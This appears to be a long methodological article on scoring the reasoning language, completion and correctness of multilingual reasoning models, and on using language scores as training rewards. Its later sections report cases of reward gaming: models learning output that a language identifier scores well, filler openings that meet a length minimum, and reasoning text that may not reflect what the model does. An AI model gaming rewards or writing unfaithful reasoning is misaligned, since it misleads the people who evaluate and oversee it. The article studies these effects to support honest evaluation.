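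Pipis and colleagues didn't compare languages, but their explanation fits the results of Li and colleagues. If a model is worse at finding the next step in Arabic than in English, it spreads its probability over more candidates and picks familiar phrases more often. Harder problems have a similar effect. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest AIME problems and 13% of the easiest. Comparisons between languages therefore need equally difficult problems.

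Runs being compared also need the same sampling settings. All the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped less at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature doesn't repair what a model has learned, though, and the smaller models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Twist and colleagues used a temperature of 0, so their models may loop less in ordinary use. Li and colleagues found their large rise in loops at a temperature of 0.7.

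For CAT-Thinking, CyberAgent also recommends a repetition penalty of 1.05 or more, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. This is sensible for ordinary use, but an evaluator who applies the penalty is testing the model and the penalty together. The evaluator should report this, because the penalty could also discourage legitimate repetition of a number or a technical term.

### How the cap affects the comparison

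Russian has an encoding factor of 1.314, so a cap of 24,576 tokens holds only about as much Russian text as 18,700 tokens would hold in English. A solution that takes 20,000 tokens in English would take about 26,300 in an exact Russian translation, and the cap would cut off only the translation. To give both languages the same room, the evaluator would have to raise the Russian cap to about 32,300 tokens. The equal cap is still the right one for a user whose provider imposes it. If the limit covers the prompt as well as the response, a prompt with more tokens leaves even less room for the response.

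Raising the cap on output length helps a model that is still making progress, but not one that is stuck in a loop. Before fine-tuning, nearly all of Qwen3-4B's failures on English problems (6.7% out of 6.8%) hit the cap without looping, and a higher cap would probably have let some of them finish. After fine-tuning, such cases accounted for only 1.4 points of the rise in failures in Russian, so the fact that less Russian text fits under the cap can't explain much of that rise.

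An evaluator can check the effect of the token cap by running the model once with a high cap and calculating how many responses would have finished under lower ones. This works because the model normally has no information about the cap, so its first 8,000 tokens should be the same whether the cap is 8,000 or 32,000. If the failure rate keeps falling as the cap rises, the reported rate depends partly on the cap.

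A low token limit can favour a model that has learned to be brief. Jinnai used a limit of 4,096 tokens both to train CAT-Thinking and to test it against the two comparison models. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B averaged 10,446 tokens on English problems. Of the 70 problems in those tests, 30 came from AIME 2026, which Jinnai also used. Jinnai's limit therefore probably cut off many of the base model's attempts at the AIME problems. This may partly explain why CAT-Thinking did well compared with English reasoning, and a test with a higher limit would show how much.

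### Answers inside unfinished traces

A trace can contain an answer long before it ends. Suppose a model writes "7 are left, but let me check again" and then loops until it reaches the cap. The user gets nothing, but a scoring program that searches the whole output may find the 7 and count the response as correct.

The Swallow team's program looks for an answer in an unclosed trace, but Twist and colleagues don't extract code from unfinished traces. Li and colleagues accept only a boxed answer or one that follows a final-answer marker, so a cut-off trace that merely mentions the right number gets no credit.

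Counting answers found in unfinished traces affects comparisons between languages. If 80% of Japanese traces and 10% of English ones are unfinished, it can raise the Japanese score far more than the English one and make the gap between them look smaller. Searching unfinished traces is a reasonable way to find out how often the model had reached the solution, but a score for what users receive should count only answers after the closing tag. Recording where each answer appeared makes it possible to calculate both scores.

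### Reasoning that continues after the closing tag

Some evaluators and developers insert the closing tag themselves when a trace gets too long. Twist and colleagues tried limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens and found that a suitable limit raised the average accuracy of CodeReason-7B, a model specialised in programming, by almost 20 percentage points. But inserting the tag also makes the rate of unclosed traces zero by design, and the model may not treat the inserted tag as the end of its reasoning.

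In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested four models with two methods that insert the ‹/think› tag once the model seems sure of its answer. Sometimes the model kept reasoning where the answer should have been, then produced its own closing tag, which the researchers call spurious termination. This happened in 34% of QwQ-32B's responses with one method and 23% with the other, but in less than 3% of Qwen3-14B's with either.

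The extra reasoning can be much longer than the answer. With one of the methods, when a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model produced extra reasoning on AIME problems, it typically wrote 4,674 tokens before its own closing tag and 463 after it. The text before the tag typically contained the word "Wait" 22 times, a common sign that a model is reconsidering. In a closer look at this model on one set of mathematics problems, no second tag appeared when the model had closed the trace itself.

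The evaluator should therefore record the source of each closing tag and check for a second one. If there is one, the text between the two tags belongs to the trace. A program that splits the response at the first tag would treat those 4,674 tokens as part of the answer and leave them out of the language count, even if the model had switched to English there.

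## Scoring language, completion and correctness together

A model can end nearly every response properly and still rarely reason in the language of the question. Li and colleagues produced such a model by training the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B further with a reward for correct answers alone. On problems in Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, only 0.3% of its responses were termination failures, but only 8.7% of its traces were in the language of the problem. Before this further training, 99.4% of the model's traces were in the right language, but 21.1% of its responses were termination failures.

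Accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference, because the two models were correct on 60.5% and 61.4% of attempts. It can even favour a model that ignores the requested language. When Barua and colleagues switched a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from reasoning in English to reasoning in the language of the problem, its accuracy fell by 28.8% on average.

### One verdict per response

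Li and colleagues give every response three yes-or-no verdicts and combine them:

J = C ∧ L ∧ T

C means the final answer is correct, L means at least half of the sampled trace is in the target language, and T means the response stayed below the token cap without a detected loop. The symbol ∧ means "and", so J is 1 for a delivered solution, which meets all three conditions, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging the three verdicts would give two thirds of the marks to a complete and correct English solution to a Korean problem, even though a user who reads only Korean can't follow it. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) reject averaging for the same reason. They multiply verdicts on meaning, language and explicit instructions such as "use one sentence", so a response that fails on any of them gets zero.

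Here are the results for four versions of Qwen3-4B, averaged over the five languages other than English. Each version gave 16 responses to each of 70 problems in each language.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct (C) | In the target language (L) | Termination failures | Delivered (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 28.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
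| After reinforcement learning, correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, language also rewarded | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

(The termination column shows failures, so lower is better. In the original table, its heading is "1−T".)

Subtracting J from C gives the share of responses that were correct but failed the language or completion requirement. This share was 47.6% for the released model, 1.2% after fine-tuning, 55.5% after training that rewarded only correctness, and 0.1% after training that also rewarded language. The last two versions have nearly the same accuracy and completion rates, but the one also rewarded for language produces twelve times as many responses that meet all three requirements.

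The two reinforcement learning runs also differed in batch size and maximum response length during training, and Li and colleagues ran each only once. They argue that such differences couldn't produce a 91-point gap in language adherence at equal accuracy, which seems right.

### How far the correctness-only result generalises

The 8.7% is an average across languages with very different results. After the correctness-only training, at least one of the 16 responses was a delivered solution for 70.0% of the Chinese problems, 7.1% of the Russian ones and none of the Spanish, French or Arabic ones.

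Training without a language reward doesn't always push a model into English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a Qwen model that already reasoned in Greek, rewarding correct answers, the right format and proper endings, but not the language. They expected the model to reason less in Greek after training, but 98.2% of its traces on Greek questions were still in Greek. The run made only one pass over 2,000 prompts and trained only an adapter, so they limit the finding to that setup.

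The difficulty of the training problems may matter too. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, a small Qwen model trained on Korean school mathematics still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps. When harder problems were added to the training data, it wrote only 14.5% of its words in Korean, but its accuracy on the same school mathematics test was higher, at 47.5% compared with 43.1%. An evaluator can't tell from the kind of reward alone whether a model still reasons in the target language, so they have to measure it after each round of training.

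### Why the rates can't be multiplied

If a paper reports C, L and T but not J, multiplying the three can give the wrong value for J. For the fine-tuned model, the product is 0.614 × 0.994 × 0.789 = 0.48, but the measured J is 0.602.

Multiplying the rates for language, completion and correctness assumes that the three are independent, so an unfinished response would be as likely to be correct as a finished one. Unfinished responses made up 21.1% of the total, and if the assumption held, about 13% of all responses would have been unfinished but correct. But only 1.2% of all responses were correct and undelivered for any reason, so at least 19.9% were both unfinished and wrong. A model that loops usually never gives an answer, so multiplying penalises it twice, once for the loop and again for the missing answer.

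The three rates only limit J to a range, from their sum minus 2 (or zero, if that is negative) up to the lowest of the three.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Lowest possible J | Highest possible J | Product | Measured J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 11.3% | 39.8% | 28.9% | 28.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.7% | 61.4% | 48.2% | 60.2% |
| Correctness only | 0.0% | 8.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Language also rewarded | 59.4% | 60.1% | 59.7% | 60.0% |

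The product is close to the measured value in three of the four cases, so someone who tried this shortcut on the released model would conclude that it works, then be wrong by 12 points on the fine-tuned one. Calculating J for each response avoids this error and needs no extra data.

### One problem at three stages

The orange-juice problem shows how the verdicts apply to actual responses. Mrs. Jones fills three glasses completely and a fourth only one third full. She must pour the same fraction of a glass from each of the first three into the fourth to make all four equal, and the problem asks for that fraction's numerator plus its denominator. She has 10/3 glasses of juice, so each glass should hold 5/6. She must pour 1/6 from each full glass, so the answer is 1 + 6 = 7.

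The table tracks the first of the 16 responses in each language. The last column shows the version trained with a reward for both language and correctness.

| Problem in | Released | After supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Correct, but in English; 2,159 tokens. Not delivered | Correct, in Spanish; 1,842 tokens. Delivered | Correct, in Spanish; 702 tokens. Delivered |
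| French | Correct, but in English; 881 tokens. Not delivered | Correct, in French, but with a loop; 12,568 tokens. Not delivered | Correct, in French; 929 tokens. Delivered |
| Arabic | Correct, but in English; 1,648 tokens. Not delivered | No answer, in Arabic, looping to the cap; 24,576 tokens. Not delivered | Correct, in Arabic; 880 tokens. Delivered |

At the successive stages, the model gets 3, 2 and 3 answers right out of 3, so fine-tuning seems to have done slight damage that later training repaired. The number of traces in the target language is 0, 3 and 3, which makes fine-tuning look like a complete success. The number of traces that end properly is 3, 1 and 3. Only the number of delivered solutions, 0, 1 and 3, rises at both steps.

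The French response after fine-tuning barely counts as a loop. With a repetition limit of 0.90 instead of 0.85, it would have counted as a delivered solution.

Li and colleagues picked this problem because it shows all the changes at once, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are. The table omits Chinese and Russian because the model gave a solution in both languages at every stage.

### A ledger of outcomes

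J shows how often a model fails to deliver, but not why. Li and colleagues therefore also sort the responses into a ledger of eight outcomes that don't overlap. Here they are with invented responses to the Korean apple problem, whose answer is 7:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Delivered | Reasons in Korean, answers 7 and stops |
| Correct in another language | Reasons in English, answers 7 and stops |
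| Correct but unfinished | Answers 7, then repeats its explanation up to the cap |
| Error in the target language | Reasons in Korean, answers 8 and stops |
| Unfinished in the target language | Repeats "let me check again" in Korean up to the cap |
| Unfinished in English | Does the same in English |
| Error in English | Reasons in English, answers 8 and stops |
| Other failure | Reasons in Japanese, answers 8 and stops |

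Some responses could fit more than one category. If a model reasons in English instead of the requested language, gives the correct answer, 7, and then loops, its response is both "correct in another language" and "correct but unfinished". The script has to check the conditions in a fixed order, and the evaluator should publish that order because it changes the total for each category.

A developer can also use the ledger to decide what to fix. The released and correctness-only versions both lose most of their correct solutions by reasoning in the wrong language, so more work on stopping would barely help. The fine-tuned and final versions have almost the same J, but only the fine-tuned one still needs work on stopping.

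### Counting one attempt or the best of several

In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues combined correctness and language in one metric, target-language pass@k. It is the chance that at least one of k responses to a problem is both correct and in the target language. They collected 16 responses per problem and set k to 4.

The obvious way to estimate this is to take four responses and see whether one succeeds, but the result would depend heavily on which four. They instead use a standard formula that averages over every possible group of k:

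pass@k = 1 − (groups of k with no success) / (all groups of k)

Suppose one response out of 16 succeeds. Of the 1,820 ways to choose four responses, 1,365 leave out the successful one, so pass@4 is 1 − 1,365/1,820 = 25%. For the same problem, pass@1 is 6% and pass@16 is 100%.

Li and colleagues use the same formula, counting only delivered solutions as successes. J@1, shown as J in the tables above, is the average share of responses that are delivered solutions. J@16 is the share of problems with at least one delivered solution among 16 responses.

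Target-language pass@k does not check termination separately, so the looping French response would pass. This has a limited effect because most unfinished responses fail on correctness anyway. After fine-tuning, J was only 1.2 points below C, even though a fifth of responses were unfinished. A separate termination check is mainly useful for explaining the failures.

A more important difference is that Ahuja and colleagues wrote their prompts in English and asked for the final answer in English. Their score therefore measures whether a model can reason in Spanish on request, while J measures what it does when the prompt itself is in Spanish.

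Allowing several attempts can hide how often a model reasons in the wrong language. When Ahuja and colleagues asked a larger Qwen3 model to reason in Spanish, 58% of its traces were in Spanish, so at most 58% of single attempts could have been both correct and in Spanish. But its target-language pass@4 was 75%.

With 16 attempts the effect is larger:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | J@1 | J@16 |
|---|---|---|
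| Released | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 60.2% | 84.6% |
| Correctness only | 5.0% | 15.4% |
| Language also rewarded | 60.0% | 81.7% |

If a model solves a problem one time in ten, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9^16 = 81%, but a user who asks once will get no solution nine times out of ten. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues more generally that as k, the number of attempts, grows, the score increasingly measures whether a model has any chance of solving a problem.

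A high J@16 is still informative. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the gap between one attempt and several as showing which solutions a model can produce but doesn't produce consistently. J@16 also fits a product that generates 16 solutions and can reliably pick the right one, such as by running tests on code. J@1 is the relevant number for someone asking a tax question in a chat window.

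Two models with the same J@1 can still differ in reliability. Suppose one model always delivers on six problems out of ten and never on the other four, while another delivers on every problem 60% of the time. Both have a J@1 of 60%. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given probability. With a minimum probability of 90%, the first model would score 60% and the second zero.

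### How certain the score is

The 1,120 responses in each language come from only 70 problems, so Li and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling whole problems. This procedure, called a bootstrap, has four steps:

1. Draw 70 problems at random from the 70, allowing repeats, and keep all 16 responses to each.
2. Calculate the score for this new set.
3. Repeat 2,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

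How much does this matter? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the uncertainty of an average score:

variance of the average = (variance between problems + average variance within a problem / K) / n

Here n is the number of problems and K the number of responses to each. Miller's example assumes that difficulty is spread evenly, so a model's chance of success on a problem is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The variance between problems is then 1/12 and the average variance within a problem is 1/6. For tests like this one, the formula gives these 95% margins of error:

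| Test | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 70 problems, 1 response each | ±11.7 points |
| 70 problems, 16 responses each | ±7.2 points |
| 70 problems, unlimited responses | ±6.8 points |
| 140 problems, 16 responses each | ±5.1 points |
| 1,120 responses wrongly treated as independent | ±2.9 points |

Treating the responses as independent makes the margin less than half as wide as it should be. Once there are 16 responses per problem, collecting more barely narrows the margin, and only adding problems can narrow it much further.

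Translations of the same problem aren't independent either. On MGSM, which contains the same school mathematics problems in ten languages, Miller found that grouping the translations of each problem made the standard error 1.88 times as large. An evaluator averaging over five languages should therefore draw each problem together with its responses in all five.

The margin of error also depends on whether the score is meant to measure accuracy on a fixed benchmark or on similar problems in general. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to make clear which they mean. The margins in the table apply to similar problems in general. For these 70 problems alone, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the responses, and the margin with 16 responses per problem would be about ±2.4 points.

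When two models answer the same problems, Miller recommends subtracting their scores problem by problem and calculating the uncertainty of the differences. This usually gives a smaller margin of error, since problems hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. *evalci*, a free software library by Chandrahas (2026), includes paired comparisons and can resample whole groups of responses.

The bootstrap fails when a model never succeeds. The released Qwen3-4B delivered no French solutions, so every resampled set also scored zero and the interval for J@16 runs from 0.0% to 0.0%. That doesn't prove the model could never deliver one. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of independent trials, or about 4% for 70 problems.

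None of these intervals accounts for the randomness of training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model three times, changing only the random seed, and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The language of the traces hardly changed, and a typical trace was entirely in Greek each time. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so the 0.4-point difference in accuracy between their two reinforcement learning runs is too small to interpret. The 91-point difference in language is far too large to attribute to one unlucky run.

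### What the joint score hides

J depends on L, which applies a threshold, so a trace that is 51% Spanish counts the same as one that is entirely Spanish. L also covers only the trace, so a response with a Spanish trace and an English reply would still count as delivered. Zhan and colleagues report both a yes-or-no language verdict and a contamination ratio, which is the share of words and similar units in the wrong language. The ratio distinguishes a Spanish answer with one English word from an answer that is mostly English.

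The joint score can also hide labelling errors. When Zhan and colleagues had people check 1,022 borderline outputs, the reviewers changed 18.2% of the component verdicts but only 15.4% of the joint ones. If an answer is wrong, correcting its language label doesn't change its joint score. An audit that checks only J will therefore miss some mistakes in C, L and T.

J also scores every failure as zero, although users would consider some failures worse than others. A Spanish speaker who reads English well may be happy with a correct English solution, and would probably prefer the released Qwen3-4B, which was correct 76.2% of the time, to any of the later versions. But someone who reads only Spanish could check almost none of the released model's reasoning.

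It is harder to say whether a fluent wrong answer is better than a loop, since it takes less compute but can mislead. After fine-tuning, 76% of properly ended responses were delivered solutions (60.2 out of 78.9). In the final version, 60% were (60.0 out of 99.5). The final version answers more often, but its answers deserve less trust.

If answers are easy to check, as with code that comes with tests, the final version is clearly better because its failed attempts waste fewer tokens. If nobody can check the answer, the loop's one advantage is that software can detect it and try again without knowing the solution, though the retry may loop too, especially on a hard problem. For medical or legal questions, a developer might reasonably prefer the model that sometimes gives no answer, but J alone would not justify that preference.

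### What to report

A report on a model's reasoning language should state:

- the model version, the language of the problem and of the instruction, any forced opening, and the sampling settings
- C, L, T and J for each language, with English for comparison, and with J calculated per response
- the language threshold, the token cap and the rule for detecting loops
- the share of responses in each outcome of the ledger
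- the number of problems, the number of responses to each, and how many attempts the score allows, with J@1 as the main result
- confidence intervals based on whole problems, and whether they apply to these problems or to similar ones
- how many times the developers repeated the training, if the report compares training methods

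## When language scores are used as training rewards

A language score is less informative once a developer has trained the model to raise it. Several teams now run a language identifier during reinforcement learning and reward the model when the identifier detects the right language. If they then test the model with the same identifier, a score near 100% may mean that the model reasons in the target language, or only that it has learned to produce text that the identifier classifies as that language.

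Langdetect labels Malay as Indonesian. If a developer rewarded only the traces it labels as Malay, ordinary Malay would earn no reward, and training would favour whatever unusual text got the Malay label. The reported score would rise while the Malay got worse. None of the studies below trained a model on Malay, but every identifier makes some mistakes, and a model that produces many thousands of attempts in training has many chances to produce text that triggers them.

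### Why developers reward language at all

Without a language reward, many models drift into English, and *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) shows that this also happens outside mathematics. The researchers trained three versions of a small Qwen model on Korean school mathematics, one with an added term for language consistency and another with harder problems mixed in. They tested all three on general-knowledge questions in Korean. The version trained on harder problems scored highest, but only 23.4% of the tokens in its output were Korean.

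Asking for other languages during training doesn't prevent this. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model make five attempts at each problem, four of them with an instruction to use a randomly chosen language. They rewarded correct answers and the right format. Before training, when the model could choose its own language for Thai problems, it answered 59% of them in Chinese and 41% in Thai. After one pass through the training data it used Chinese for 82%, after two it used English for 72%, and after three it used English for 99.7%. The researchers wanted accuracy, and this method improved it more than training on English attempts alone, but a Thai reader would no longer have been able to follow the reasoning.

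### Three reward formulas

Li and colleagues used three rewards. C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ℓ is a language score between 0 and 1:

- correctness only: C
- additive: 0.7 × C + 0.3 × ℓ
- gated: C × (0.7 + 0.3 × ℓ)

Here is what four responses to an Arabic problem would earn:

| Response | Correctness only | Additive | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, entirely in Arabic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
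| Correct, entirely in English | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, entirely in Arabic | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong, entirely in English | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first formula does not reward the model for using Arabic. The additive formula does, but it also gives a reward of 0.3 to a wrong answer in perfect Arabic. Gating removes that reward because it multiplies the language score by C, which is 0 when the answer is wrong.

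Gating has a price, which is that it pulls less strongly towards the target language on hard problems. Suppose a model solves 60% of some set of problems when it reasons in English and 40% when it reasons in Arabic. Its average reward would be:

- additive: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 in English, and 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58 in Arabic
- gated: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 in English, and 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 in Arabic

The additive reward favours Arabic here, and the gated one slightly favours English. In general, the gated reward favours Arabic only if the model's accuracy in Arabic is more than 70% of its accuracy in English. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a model that already reasoned in the target language almost every time, training it with the additive reward for 200 steps, and then switching to the gated one. By then the model was probably making too few English attempts for training to strengthen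 them.

All three runs also penalized length, taking up to 1 point off any response that came within 2,048 tokens of the cap. Under the additive formula, an Arabic loop that ran to the cap would get about 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, while a short wrong answer in Arabic would get 0.3. A model could therefore raise its reward by about 1 point by ending its response sooner, even if the answer was still wrong. This fits the final results, in which finished wrong answers largely replaced loops.

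### Where the reward went

Li and colleagues found that wrong answers received between 44% and 82% of the total reward during the additive phase, with a peak of 92% early on. Language scores rose to nearly 100% while accuracy stayed low.

Those percentages don't mean that training is teaching the model to be wrong. Suppose a model writes perfect Arabic but gets most of the problems wrong, so that only 20 of its 100 responses are correct. The correct responses earn 1 point each, or 20 in total, and the wrong ones earn 0.3 each for language, or 24 in total, so wrong answers receive 55% of the reward. But training compares each response's reward with the expected reward. If every response earns the same 0.3 for language, that part cancels out, and a correct answer is still worth 0.7 more than a wrong one.

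The additive bonus is harmful on problems that the model never solves. The rewards for different attempts at these problems differ only because of the language score, so training can teach the model only to write better Arabic while still giving a wrong answer. The gated reward gives no credit to any of these attempts.

Late in the additive phase, 20.5% of training responses were both correct and in the target language, compared with 43.8% late in the gated phase. On the separate test problems, however, the additive checkpoint had at least one delivered solution among 16 attempts for 83.4% of problems, and the final gated checkpoint did for 81.7%. The comparison isn't fair, because the gated phase continued from the additive one with a shorter cap and larger batches. Gating is a sensible precaution, but Li and colleagues haven't shown that it produces a better model.

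### Other ways to pay for language

Other teams have set the rewards differently. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler and colleagues) gives a language bonus only for correct answers. *ReasonXL* (Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues, 2026) adds separate rewards for accuracy, language and format, and subtracts points for repetition. Its language reward uses a fastText identifier to score the trace and the answer, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. If the requested language is German, an English trace followed by a German answer therefore still gets about 40% of the language reward.

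Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) take the strictest approach in *Think Natively*. Their model, M-Thinker, gets −1 unless langdetect finds only the requested language in both the trace and the answer. A correct answer that passes this test earns 1 point, plus up to 1 more if a judge model finds that the intermediate results match those in one of M-Thinker's own English traces. For comparison, they trained a version with a milder reward that adds 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for language.

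The table shows the reward that a response with perfect format and no repetition would receive. The scales differ between rows, so rewards can be compared only within a row.

| Reward | Correct, target language | Correct, English | Wrong, target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, additive | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Li and colleagues, gated | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Dobler and colleagues | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
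| Gurgurov and colleagues | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, mild | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, strict | 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 |

Only the strict reward gives a wrong answer in the target language a higher score than a correct one in English. It also worked far more reliably than the mild reward. After training on Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, a 1.5-billion-parameter model passed the language test on 99.2% of its responses across those languages with the strict reward, and on none with the mild one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the mild reward passed at least 90% of the time in four of the languages but 0% in Korean. The Korean result is hard to explain, because before training the model had passed about as rarely in Thai (2.2%), where the mild reward worked, as in Korean (2.5%).

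### What the readable traces cost

These rewards do produce traces that people can read, and sometimes at little cost. Gurgurov and colleagues started with two models that reasoned in English on every test. They fine-tuned each one on about 2.5 million translated examples in a single language and then applied reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning moved between 72.5% and 96.5% of the reasoning into the target language but lowered accuracy in every case. After reinforcement learning, the figure was 100% throughout, and most of the accuracy had come back:

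| Language | SmolLM3-3B, original | SmolLM3-3B, final | OpenThinker3-7B, original | OpenThinker3-7B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5 | 63.7 | 59.9 | 60.7 |
| Italian | 64.9 | 70.2 | 63.3 | 64.7 |
| Spanish | 66.0 | 63.0 | 69.9 | 57.6 |
| French | 64.5 | 61.8 | 67.9 | 58.7 |

Each figure is an average over six tests, which can hide large differences between them. In German, OpenThinker3-7B fell from 44.3 to 28.6 on graduate-level science questions but gained 11 points on school mathematics and 14 on regional knowledge questions. The final models also had a system prompt in the target language that told them to think first. The original models had no system prompt, so some of the gains may come from the prompt.

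The language reward's apparent effect on accuracy depends heavily on what you compare the trained model with. After one round of training, the smaller M-Thinker was correct on 35.6% of problems in its training languages, slightly above the original model's 34.8%. The same model trained on the same problems with a reward for accuracy alone reached 50.0%, but none of its responses passed the language test. For the larger model, the figures were 57.2% for M-Thinker, 58.6% for the original and 65.9% for accuracy alone. The language requirement therefore removed most of the accuracy that training could have added to the smaller model, and all of it for the larger one.

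Dobler and colleagues make the fairer comparison on a much larger scale, with nine models and 11 languages. They trained each model once with a bonus for reasoning in the language of the prompt and once with a bonus for reasoning in English. The English version scored only 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points higher on average, depending on the model, though the gap was considerably larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. These averages leave out the hardest cases, because they cover only the combinations of model and language in which both bonuses controlled the language. Some individual results were much worse. A small Gemma model from Google, trained to reason in Swahili, scored lower on easy mathematics than it had before training, while the version trained on the same Swahili prompts to reason in English improved substantially.

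### When the model never tries the language

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows sometimes. If a model is asked to reason in Japanese but makes four attempts at a problem without using it, all four get the same language reward, and the model learns nothing about language from comparing them.

Jinnai encountered this with Qwen-3-8B. After brief supervised fine-tuning and 15,000 steps with a reward for Japanese reasoning, only 3.1% of the model's traces contained any Japanese, no more than after 4,000 steps. A version that had first been given extensive further training on Japanese text reached 100% within a few hundred steps. Jinnai concludes that both the Japanese pretraining and the language reward were necessary.

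That may be true of this recipe, but it's too strong as a general rule. Jinnai stopped the fine-tuning early so that the model would develop its own style of reasoning instead of imitating translated English. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 56,307 traces without any such pretraining. When given problems in five other languages, the model then wrote 99.7% of its traces in the language of the problem. They didn't test Japanese, but more fine-tuning would be an obvious thing to try before more pretraining. Dobler and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding a language only if the model already used it in at least 2.5% of its traces.

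### "Am I permitted to solve this problem?"

Jinnai's successful model, CAT-Thinking, learned to begin most of its traces with a strange question in Japanese about whether it was permitted to solve this type of problem. The question was usually followed by a yes and then by work on the problem. It opened 84.8% of the non-empty traces (643 of 758), including every trace on AIME mathematics and on MBPP, a programming test, but only 31% of those on HumanEval, another programming test.

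Jinnai suspects the reward is the cause. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, a trace had to be at least 10 tokens long to receive any reward, and a stock question is an easy way to reach that length. Minimums like this are often used to stop models from skipping straight to the answer. Wu and colleagues, for example, require 100 characters. The explanation is plausible, but Jinnai presents it as a hypothesis and didn't test it by training a version without the minimum.

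The 10-token minimum may not fully explain the question about permission. The example traces in the paper run from 941 to 3,278 characters, so they would pass the minimum without the question, although the model could have learned to include it earlier in training. The minimum also doesn't explain why the question is about permission, when any filler would do. In several examples, the question is followed by a statement that the problem falls into no prohibited category, which sounds like a safety check. The model may have learned this from its fine-tuning data, which another model had translated into Japanese. Searching those translations for the phrase would be a quick test.

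The sentence contains hiragana, so including it in an otherwise English trace would be enough to pass Jinnai's test for Japanese. That doesn't seem to have happened here, but no language score would have detected the habit, because the sentence is good Japanese.

Rewarding or penalizing written reasoning could also teach a model to change what it writes without changing what it does, which would be more harmful than an odd opening line.

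### Checking a score the model was trained on

The first safeguard is to measure the language with a language identifier that was not used in training. Zhang and colleagues use the same langdetect rule for the reward and for their reported results. Gurgurov and colleagues use fastText to filter the training data, calculate the reward and measure the outcome. Their figures of 99% and 100% are probably close to the truth, because identifiers are good at recognising long passages of French or German. Checking them with a second identifier would still have taken little work.

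A second language identifier, not used for the reward, is useful when run both before and after training. Suppose the identifier used for the reward puts the target-language share at 40% before training and 99% after, while the second gives 38% and 70%. The two nearly agreed before training, so the 29-point gap afterward suggests that the model has learned something specific to the first identifier. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are correct than it may seem, because two identifiers trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

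An evaluator should also test languages and tasks that weren't in the training. When Dobler and colleagues trained models to reason in a single language, the models used that language in 94.9% of traces on problems written in it. On problems in other languages, they reasoned in the training language 51.0% of the time, the problem's language 35.0%, and English 9.0%. So a model trained to reason in French might well reason in French about a question asked in Korean. Testing it only in French wouldn't show whether it had learned to match the user's language or just to write French. Models trained on all 11 languages consistently matched the language of the prompt, even when they hadn't been trained on that language.

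More training can weaken transfer to unseen languages without lowering the average score for the training languages. The training for the smaller M-Thinker included no Arabic, but the share of its Arabic responses that passed the language test rose from 0.6% to 33.3% after one round. After a second round, it fell to 11.0%, while the average for the training languages rose from 99.2% to 99.5%. Spanish and Vietnamese, also absent from the training, stayed above 98%, so testing only one unseen language can miss a problem in another.

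Finally, someone who knows the language has to read some of the traces, though a few are often enough. If a habit appears in 84.8% of traces, reading two at random gives a 98% chance of seeing it. On HumanEval, where the rate was 31%, reading nine would give a chance of more than 95%. A habit that appears in 5% of traces would require reading 59 for the same chance. Sorting the traces by their first sentence is even quicker and would have revealed CAT-Thinking's question immediately, but this method finds only habits that appear at the start.

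## Testing whether the target-language text carries the reasoning

A trace can be entirely in Korean and end normally without having produced the answer that follows it. If a model writes "3 × 4 = 12. 5개를 먹으면 7개가 남습니다" ("3 × 4 = 12. If someone eats 5, 7 are left") on the apple problem and then answers 7, the written 12 may have led to the 7. But there are other explanations:

- The model had already worked out the 7 internally, and the text only reports it.
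- The model represented the steps in a form closer to English, and the Korean text is a rendering of them.
- The text is filler. Every extra token gives the model another round of computation, and a row of dots might have helped just as much.

The second possibility worries some researchers who want to use these models to study culture and society. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) warns that a trace can read well in the target language and still rest on English-centred concepts, and that researchers lack tools to detect this.

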